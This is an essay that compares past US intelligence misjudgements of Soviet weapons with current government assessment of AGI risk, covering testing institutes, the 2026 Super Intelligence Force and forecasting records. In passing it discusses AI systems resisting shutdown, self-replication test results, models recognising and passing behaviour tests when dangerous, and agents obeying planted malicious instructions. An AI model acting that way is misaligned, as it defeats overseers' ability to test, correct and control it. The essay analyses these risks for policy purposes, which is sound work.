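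The analysts' main mistake was underestimating how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had little good ore, and the United States and Britain were buying up supplies elsewhere. But in late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant had begun sending very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. It was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, could only be for making uranium metal, and there was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Shipping papers showed some of the calcium going to a known uranium plant near Moscow.

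In June 1947 the CIA's analysts wrote that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project as large as the calcium implied. They trusted the reserves figure and concluded that the project was going badly. The figure was too low, because the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists would need at least as long as the Americans had taken to get from a first small reactor to a bomb. But Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. They also had a published American account of the project, help from German scientists, and information from spies. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test for the National Security Archive, writes that espionage saved them a year or two. In 1950, the CIA still believed that espionage had not helped them at all.

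A State Department memo attached to the July 1949 estimate shows that officials were becoming more confident shortly before the first Soviet nuclear test. Its author, R. Gordon Arneson, wrote that reliable intelligence now supported "what were previously educated guesses". A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material that slows down neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, and the two practical choices were heavy water and very pure graphite. The agencies had proof that the Soviets were starting to produce heavy water on a large scale, but nobody had heard even rumours of them using graphite. A programme based only on heavy water could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson added that a graphite reactor could not be ruled out, and the Soviets had in fact used one to make the plutonium for their bomb.

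Air samples showed that the estimate was wrong. On September 3, 1949, filters on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. All 111 of the detection system's earlier alerts had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Senior officials, including Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted such a system even though analysts did not expect a test soon. It had been running routinely only since that spring. On September 20, while scientists elsewhere in the government were studying the debris, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

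Hillenkoetter told Congress that the agencies had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date they had thought possible. The date they had called most probable was off by almost four years.

Some well-informed people did worse. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to take 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman thought they would never build one. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could support the work. British intelligence did better, forecasting a Soviet bomb by January 1951, although it too relied on the supposed shortage of uranium.

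### The missile gap

The US agencies made the opposite mistake about Soviet long-range missiles, forecasting too many. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By early 1960 they had cut their forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 missiles on launchers. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

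In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers, which was still too high. Historians usually put the number of operational launchers at about four. The United States already had dozens of long-range missiles at the time.

The analysts had very little evidence of missiles in the field. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it stopped in May 1960, after the Soviets shot one down. So the analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would want a large force quickly. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, and Moscow had decided to deploy only a few while its engineers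 developed better ones.

In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, so a high estimate suited it. This fits the institutional explanation, but the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to prefer a low estimate. Theirs was closer to the truth, but nobody could have known that from the services' motives.

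Satellite photographs settled the argument. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by the next summer further flights had covered most of the places where analysts expected to find missile bases. The bases were large and needed railways or good roads, so satellites could find them. If a photograph showed no base, analysts could treat that as good evidence that none was there. They could not easily do the same with Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories.

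### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Satellites were much less useful for detecting biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Western agencies suspected that it was cheating, especially after an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government correctly suspected an accident at a military laboratory, and in the 1980s it publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty.

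The agencies were therefore right that the programme existed, but they had not recognized its size or purpose. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that employed thousands of people on weapons research at sites across the Soviet Union. They were working on diseases such as plague, and some of the weapons were meant for long-range missiles. Many Western specialists had expected biological weapons to be used only on or near a battlefield, if at all.

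In overhead images, a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, and much of the Soviet weapons work took place in institutes that also did ordinary research. Western experts may also have assumed that Moscow saw these weapons as they did. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they had little military value.

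British and American officials followed up Pasechnik's account by visiting Soviet laboratories from January 1991. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. That year a second defector, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave a fuller description of the programme. Some of his claims about what the scientists had achieved remain hard to check.

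Pasechnik, like Curveball, was a scientist who gave a foreign intelligence service a technically plausible account of a hidden biological weapons programme. But British officers could question Pasechnik at length, and inspectors later saw some of the places he had described, whereas American analysts relied on Curveball for years without interviewing him. An agency that distrusted every lone defector would have avoided the mistake about Iraq but dismissed Pasechnik's accurate account of Biopreparat.

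### What three weapons can show

These three cases are well known because the agencies got something badly wrong, so they have the same selection problem as the inquiries. Two are underestimates and one is an overestimate. Adding the Allies' overestimate of the German atomic bomb program during the Second World War would make two of each. These cases can't be used to estimate how often agencies misjudge new weapons, or in which direction.

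These failures are better evidence of how such errors can arise. Each time, the analysts lacked direct evidence and filled the gap with an assumption. They trusted old geological surveys in their estimate of the Soviet bomb, assumed Moscow would build as many missiles as it could, and probably expected it to share American doubts about biological weapons. All three assumptions were reasonable at first. The bomb estimate is the hardest to defend, because the analysts had good evidence against their assumption and explained it away. The missile estimate is easier to excuse, since hardly anyone outside the Soviet government knew how few missiles it had deployed.

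New evidence, rather than better argument, exposed all three errors. The Army and Navy had argued for lower missile numbers a year before satellites proved them closer to the truth, but they failed to persuade the other agencies. Three cases prove little, however, because even if argument alone corrected half of all such errors, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three cases picked at random all needed new evidence. These three were also not picked at random, which makes it harder to generalize from them.

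The air-sampling flights are perhaps the most useful precedent. Strauss and his allies only had to persuade the government that a Soviet bomb test was possible and that the United States should be able to detect one. They could do this without winning the argument about when the test would happen. It is harder to build a detector for something nobody has seen. By 1949 people knew what an atomic explosion was, whereas experts still disagree about what AGI would look like and whether anyone would recognize it.

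## What government bodies have said about advanced AI

No National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on AGI is public. The agencies keep most estimates secret, so a classified one may exist. Outsiders have to rely on reports, threat assessments and test results that the American and British governments have published since 2016. Intelligence analysts wrote only some of these, and most address a broader question than how dangerous AGI might be.

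### Two early dismissals

In October 2016 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee covered topics from self-driving cars to jobs, and included a few paragraphs on AGI, which it called General AI. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades". It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

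The committee relied on expert opinion, citing a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That is barely compatible with the committee's conclusion of "at least decades". Readers would be unlikely to guess from that conclusion that a researcher who spread a 50% chance evenly over the 24 years to 2040 would have given human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2028.

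The forecast has not yet proved wrong, and will do so only if AGI arrives before about 2036. The advice to policymakers has held up less well. By the end of 2023, the British and American governments had both set up institutes to test the newest AI models for dangerous abilities, partly because of the concerns the committee had set aside.

The committee did recommend that officials track milestones in AI and report on them regularly to senior leaders, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was close. These recommendations resemble two of the four steps against surprise attack, listing the signs of danger and collecting intelligence on them. But Obama left office three months later, and his successor did not have to follow the advice.

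JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, mainly on defence, gave a harsher assessment in January 2017. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked the group about AI and AGI research relevant to the Defense Department. JASON described AGI as a small research area that attracted far more attention than its size or results deserved. It wrote that claims that AI posed an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, because those claims came from predictions about AGI rather than from the parts of AI that were advancing fastest.

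That reasoning has held up poorly. JASON treated AGI as a separate field with its own researchers, but the most general AI systems built since then came out of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. JASON had correctly identified deep learning as the part of AI making rapid progress. It also recognized that nobody had a good way to verify how a deep network would behave. JASON discussed this as an engineering problem for military buyers, but the same problem is one of the main reasons people fear losing control of a more capable system.

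### What intelligence agencies have published

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in March 2021, in *Global Trends 2040*. The NIC had published an unclassified report of this kind every four years since 1997 to help new administrations think about the long term. It consulted outside experts and said that the report was not the agreed view of all the intelligence agencies. *Global Trends 2040* discusses AI at length as an influence on jobs, surveillance and war, but it mentions loss of control only as "runaway AI", in a list of man-made existential risks that also includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The NIC considered such events improbable and hard to forecast, but gave no probability for any of them. A brief mention does not show that the agencies had studied the risk closely, since the possibility of Libyans flying a plane into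 the World Trade Center was also on file before the 2001 attacks.

The agencies' annual threat assessment carries more weight because it is their joint view, which the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) presents to Congress. In 2023 the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading too fast for companies and governments to prevent dangerous outcomes. In March 2025 they concentrated on China, judging that Beijing "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They described how China might use AI for surveillance, weapons and disinformation, but did not assess whether anyone might lose control of an advanced system.

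The judgment about China was safe and hardly required secret information, because the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The judgment also fell within the agencies' remit, which is to assess foreign threats. That remit would not cover an accident at a laboratory in California, however serious.

Other official bodies also saw AGI mainly as a race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Although this was a proposal rather than an assessment, the commission assumed an answer to a question the agencies had not publicly addressed, namely how much of the danger from AGI comes from a rival acquiring it first.

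British officials came closer to assessing loss of control. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science found that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable AI that was misaligned or poorly controlled, though it added that many experts thought the probability very low. This was a fair summary of what was known, but it is little help in deciding whether to act. When missing a threat would be catastrophic, even a very low probability can justify a warning, and "very low" is too vague to show whether this one does.

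In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It thought the more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and highly likely to be limited to attackers with expertise and resources. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. The date and the attacker both fit the forecast, but this is only one case, and an earlier campaign could have gone unnoticed. The forecast also covered a familiar kind of threat over two years, and scored forecasts suggest that analysts are fairly good at predicting those.

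The NIC no longer has a group whose main job is to look twenty years ahead, though analysts elsewhere can still study AGI. Its Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, was preparing a new edition in 2025. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, announced that she was closing the group as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40%. Her office said the draft violated analytic standards and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities. It did not publish the draft, so outsiders cannot check the accusation, which is part of a wider dispute over who is politicizing intelligence.

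### Bodies that test the models

A government can examine an AI model if the company that built it agrees, an option Western analysts did not have with Soviet bombs. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The institute's technical staff test models, sometimes before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons.

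The institute also tests for some abilities that a system would need to escape control. In December 2025 it published trends from two years of work on more than 30 models. One group of tests measured skills needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model onto it. The success rate on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute still thought models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions.

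These figures are much better evidence than anything available for the 2016 report, but they measure what a model can do in an artificial setting, not the probability of a disaster. Estimating that probability also requires judging whether a model would try to copy itself, whether its developer would notice, and how much harm would follow. A good result applies only to the models tested. But if several independent groups repeat the tests on each new model, they can at least see how fast an ability is improving.

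The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. In the White House's national security memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Biden gave it the job of arranging voluntary tests of AI models before release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last two are close to the loss of control that the intelligence agencies had left out. In November 2024, *US Government Team Formed to Serve as AI Watchdog* (Smith, 2024) reported that a new government team on AI risks had brought the institute together with defence, energy and other agencies.

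In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of its best-known evaluations since then compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding is useful for security, and anyone with the models can repeat the test. But the choice of subject shows that rivalry with China can influence a testing body too.

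According to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing*, testing became more urgent in 2026 in large part because of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released confidentially in April and that could find critical software vulnerabilities. On June 2, Trump ordered agencies to develop evaluation frameworks for advanced AI rapidly, as summarized in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's secret networks, has a central part in testing American models, so it can see evidence that analysts who study only foreign countries would miss.

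On August 4 the White House went over an AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A developer could train a model to pass published tests, which is a reason to keep some secret. But without even a list of the subjects tested, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers loss of control or only misuse by people.

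### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" only for an AI system far more capable than people. According to The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*, the executive order that introduced the new term kept the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for now and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose another. The name is therefore not evidence that the government thinks AGI has arrived.

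Trump said the task force would coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force must also produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

The 120 days end on February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. But as Stan reported, the count began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, which would make the deadline February 12. The charter allows an extension or the transfer of the work to a government agency. As of December 3, 2026, the task force had not published a report or announced an extension.

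The White House has released few details of the charter, but according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The task force will look at sectors such as finance, energy, transport and farming, and at threats to biosecurity and the water supply. It will also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

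Loss of control does not appear by name in these accounts. The task force commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers, which is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third comes closest to loss of control, but it could refer either to AI systems escaping their developers' control or only to who is liable when a system does damage.

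Clayton's public remarks have mostly been about liability. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said on October 17, in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. That rule is sensible for incidents a company can repair afterwards, but it would do little good if the damage were irreversible.

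Neither document will be an NIE, at least as officials have described them. Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, will lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks, who co-chairs the council of science advisers, argued publicly in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had been wrong. He may have been right, and a study needs a leader with some view of the subject. But in an NIE, the agencies would agree on the text without policymakers in the room and record their dissents. Nobody has said that the risk study will include dissents.

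Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and was later a federal prosecutor in New York. He became DNI on August 3, 2026 (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). His background suits the part of the job that involves getting companies to report their mistakes. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that he was mostly well reviewed in Washington and focused on using current law. The task force's outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, who led a secret group planning for a Soviet collapse in 1990 and was national security adviser during the September 11 attacks.

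Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that falling behind would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them.

Clayton could be right. If the main danger is that a hostile government uses AGI against the United States, a lead reduces that danger, and a country that is well ahead can also slow down for safety. But if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control, hurrying to build AGI first may increase the risk, and the leader would be the first to face it. A risk assessment ought to weigh these dangers against each other, but Clayton had answered the question before his task force met, much as the Senate had in its 2002 request about Iraq.

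Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and a member of the task force, called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. In October the Justice Department set up its own AI task force to work with Clayton's. Its founding memorandum, which the National Law Review describes, is about foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law using AI as a tool.

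The most promising part of the plan for future assessments is the reporting system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of three vice chairs, is to develop ways for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". An agency that received every such report in a common format could look for patterns that no single company would see. The system's usefulness would depend largely on what "other issues" covers, and on whether a company has to report a model that behaved strangely in a test but did no harm. Reporting is voluntary for now.

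Companies have also promised to set up controls. On December 3, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to stop models from gaining access to computer systems "in unexpected ways", so the accord covers a form of loss of control. But the task force's report is due within about two weeks of the second deadline, so unless the task force gets an extension, it will have almost no evidence of whether the controls work.

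### An early judgment about encryption

The US government has already had to assess one new danger from AI at short notice. In late 2026, AI companies privately told officials about discoveries that affected some encryption systems that were in use. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

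The NSA issued its own statement the same day, calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged operators of the most secret government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that an unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems that this encryption relies on. Anthropic did not think its work was an immediate threat either.

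ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* describes the agencies as unable to agree, but quotes Steve Povolny, a security researcher, who thought the two statements were "answering different questions". He has a good case. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, once they have the means. If a message has to stay secret for x years, and replacing the encryption takes y years, then messages sent just before the change are exposed if someone breaks the old encryption within:

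x + y years

If secrets have to stay safe for 20 years and an upgrade takes five, a method of attack that is 24 years away is already a problem, though not an immediate one.

The joint statement is also hard to interpret because it would be true if the threat were immediate but narrow, or widespread but several years off. A network operator would need to know which, but the agencies gave no probability or date. They said they reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies that supplied the discoveries also helped judge how serious they were. That may have been unavoidable, since few people outside the companies had seen the work, though the NSA employs some of the world's best cryptographers, who could check the mathematics themselves.

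The task force and the companies met the next day and repeated the reassuring assessment. The White House's account of the meeting, as CNA relayed it, did not mention the NSA's warning of a "significant threat".

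## Which past failures are likely to recur in judging AGI risk

A past error is a guide to judging AGI risk only if the conditions that produced it still hold. In 2002 UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years, and one informant supplied nearly all the reporting on mobile laboratories. AI analysts work under different conditions, though not always better ones.

### Imagination

Before September 11, many people had thought of a suicide hijacking, but nobody had the job of identifying the warning signs and asking intelligence collectors to look for them. Al Qaeda's record also made the group look like a nuisance.

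Officials have thought about losing control of AI, too. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the nonprofit research organization RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee on March 25, 2025, that an AGI might resist being turned off (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). The next day about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, met in Ottawa for a workshop co-hosted by the office that supports Canada's prime minister. The participants considered five futures, including one with a "rogue" superintelligence that nobody could control (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, *AI National Security Scenarios*).

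Governments seem to have done less about the later steps. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. Several speakers complained that official work was fragmented and mostly about today's AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Their complaint may be partly out of date, since the NSA is now central to testing models. But most recorded AI incidents have still caused small, repairable harm, such as the 20 incomplete visa applications, and a government that judged the risk by them would prepare for similar incidents.

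Agencies will have repeated the error if an AI system shows a known sign of danger and none of them had asked to be told about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), proposes two signs that should make governments rethink any assumption that AGI is far off. The first is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The second is AI doing more than half of AI research. An agency could test for the first, but it would need AI companies' help to measure the second.

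### Shared assumptions

In misjudging Iraq, the agencies shared an assumption, read contrary evidence as support for it, and did not notice how many of their reports came from one man. Groupthink in Janis's sense describes this error poorly.

AGI analysts will find it harder than past intelligence analysts did to overlook other views. Sarma and colleagues found that even co-workers with similar backgrounds and the same evidence often disagree sharply about how soon AGI will come and how risky it is. This disagreement helps only if the people drafting an assessment hear it.

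The other two conditions could easily hold. Forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, and a dozen forecasts may contain much less information than they seem to. Analysts could also interpret any safety test result as consistent with what they already believe. If they cannot say before a test which result would change their minds, the Iraq error is probably recurring.

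### Political pressure

Rovner's two conditions for pressure were a leader's public commitment to a controversial policy and serious opposition at home. The first clearly holds. Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation and told executives in September 2026, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," as The Business Times reported. Officials cited by Hindustan Times said the Super Intelligence Force would leave risk management mainly to industry. So the task force had largely chosen its policy before it assessed the danger.

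It is harder to judge whether the opposition is serious enough for Rovner's model to apply. But analysts now also remember the dismissals of 2025, whereas political pressure in 2002 did not depend on such a memory. Of the three mechanisms, political pressure most closely matches present conditions.

A reassuring report would not prove that anyone had applied pressure, because the administration may be right. Pressure would be more likely if successive drafts became more confident without new information, as the Iraq assessments did, or if they dropped a subject, such as loss of control, that earlier drafts had covered.

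### How AGI differs from a foreign weapon

American intelligence agencies spent the Cold War trying to learn what a hostile government was hiding. Much AGI research, by contrast, is public. But according to Sarma and colleagues, the most informative data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of who wrote which code, belong to the companies. As Mitre pointed out, the government is not developing this technology. Analysts could therefore know a good deal about the science and still lack the few facts that matter most. To get those facts about an American company's system, they would have to ask for them or rely on a law that required disclosure, because the agencies' usual methods are meant for foreign targets.

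Analysts can also test AI systems, but the scores go out of date quickly. When researchers introduced MMLU in 2020, as a deliberately hard exam covering 57 subjects, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the level of human experts. When an answer option was hidden from an MMLU question, GPT-4 could also guess it 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training.

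Testing what a model can do is easier than testing what it would do if it thought nobody was watching. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a behaviour test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 3%. If a dangerous model can usually recognize the test and would pass 80% of the time, the probability falls only to about 17%:

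(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A test that would almost rule out the first dangerous model would give the analyst very little evidence about the second. An agency with excellent tests could still face the uncertainty that Betts thought unavoidable.

Speed causes a different problem. Four leading companies released major new models in 25 days in late 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment by a large group of scientists, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing faster than its publishing schedule. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete, in terms of how long a human expert would take. By its figures, which Sarma and colleagues cite, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 2007 estimate on Iran took seventeen months to write. In that time, the tasks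 would have become longer by a factor of:

2^(17/7) ≈ 5.4

Even the task force's 120 days would allow an increase of about half, and METR found in December 2025 that a new model was above the trend. If AI began to automate its own development, the fastest progress might also happen inside a company before it released anything. An annual assessment could then be accurate about every public model but badly wrong about the more important models that companies had not yet released.

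### RAND's five problems

Mitre's testimony, based on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd, identifies five national security problems that AGI poses. Some resemble questions that intelligence agencies have answered for decades.

| Problem | What it means | How familiar it is to intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | AGI suddenly gives one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that disables any retaliation | Fairly familiar. It resembles judging when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, except that an American company may get there first. |
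| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes countries powerful, and those that adopt it well gain influence | Partly familiar. It resembles measuring the Soviet economy's decline, but nobody yet knows which measures matter. |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI guides people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons | Familiar. Agencies already follow terrorists who want such weapons, though many more people might now be capable of making them. |
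| Artificial entities | AGI acts on its own, outside human control | Unfamiliar. There may be no government or group behind it, and no past behaviour to study. |
| Instability | Countries racing for AGI misread one another and start a conflict | Familiar. Agencies have long assessed what rivals intend and fear. |

Familiar problems can still be hard to judge, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was, but agencies at least know whom to watch and have some experience of how their own judgments go wrong. They have almost no such knowledge or experience with artificial entities. An analyst who wants to know whether China will attack Taiwan can study speeches by China's leaders, its military exercises and its past decisions. To judge whether an AI system will resist its developer's control, an analyst needs to know how the developer trained it and what it did in tests.

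Intelligence agencies are therefore likely to give familiar problems more than their share of attention. Their 2025 threat assessment already fits this pattern by emphasizing China, as Zegart would have expected, though that emphasis is also partly due to their legal remit.

### Dismissing the danger and exaggerating a rival

An agency might dismiss AGI risk as speculation because nobody can point to an example and predictions of AGI have often been wrong. Participants at the Capitol meeting spoke of "wild expectations" going back to the field's beginnings. An analyst who has seen several such predictions fail has good reason to discount the next one.

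Failed predictions of AGI are a weaker reason to dismiss its risks than they seem, because they show that people are bad at predicting when AGI will arrive, not that it is far away. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about his own field, but people retell it because he was wrong, and experts have also rightly dismissed many ideas. The better argument against dismissing AGI risk is that even a low probability of an irreversible disaster is enough to justify a warning.

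The opposite error would be to exaggerate a rival's progress, as the agencies did when they assumed that Moscow wanted a large missile force quickly. Analysts could make a similar mistake by treating a large Chinese investment in AI as proof that China is rushing to build AGI. Participants at the Capitol meeting warned against describing the competition as a simple race, because China has focused more on spreading AI through existing industries, while American companies often emphasize breakthroughs.

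This kind of false alarm could do harm before anyone discovered it. According to Mitre, what countries believe about a rival's AGI could matter as much as what the rival has. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that feared falling permanently behind might sabotage its rival's AI projects, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. As a precedent, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They argue that the threat of sabotage could deter reckless projects, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. This would work only if each side knew fairly accurately what the other was building.

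Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became a target the industry worked to meet. Sarma and colleagues expect AGI forecasts to influence funding and policy similarly. An official judgment that China was two years from AGI might lead American companies to relax their safety checks, and Chinese officials could then cite the American rush as a reason to hurry.

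How sure a government should be before it joins such a race depends on the costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of losing control of an AGI is 2% if its developer takes care and 6% if it hurries. If a rival is close behind, there is also a 10% chance of a disaster of equal size caused by the rival, which hurrying would cut to 5%. Let q be the probability that the rival is close. Hurrying is the safer course when:

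6 + 5q < 2 + 10q, or q > 0.8

With these numbers, a government should hurry only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival is close. Different numbers would give a different threshold, and some would make hurrying always right or always wrong. But an agency that raised its judgment that a rival is close from "possible" to "probable" could change the decision, even if it didn't assess the risk of losing control.

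An agency can dismiss the risk of losing control of AGI and exaggerate a rival's progress in the same document, because these are errors about different dangers. The most dangerous combination would be to leave out loss of control as too speculative while treating thin evidence of Chinese progress as solid. Conversely, a government worried only about loss of control might slow down its own companies and miss a secret project abroad.

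### Have forecasters judged AI better?

Expert panels and superforecasters are the obvious alternative to intelligence analysts, and some of their forecasts about AI have been scored. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

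| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four errors are closer to one mistake, because anyone who underestimated language models would have done badly on all four. The forecasters greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not sceptical of technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule such as "the trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

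The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so a government cannot use the accuracy scores to decide whose estimate of AGI risk to trust.

Later panels also underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The gain was smaller than it sounds, because 33% meant five of fifteen problems, and earlier models had together solved three.

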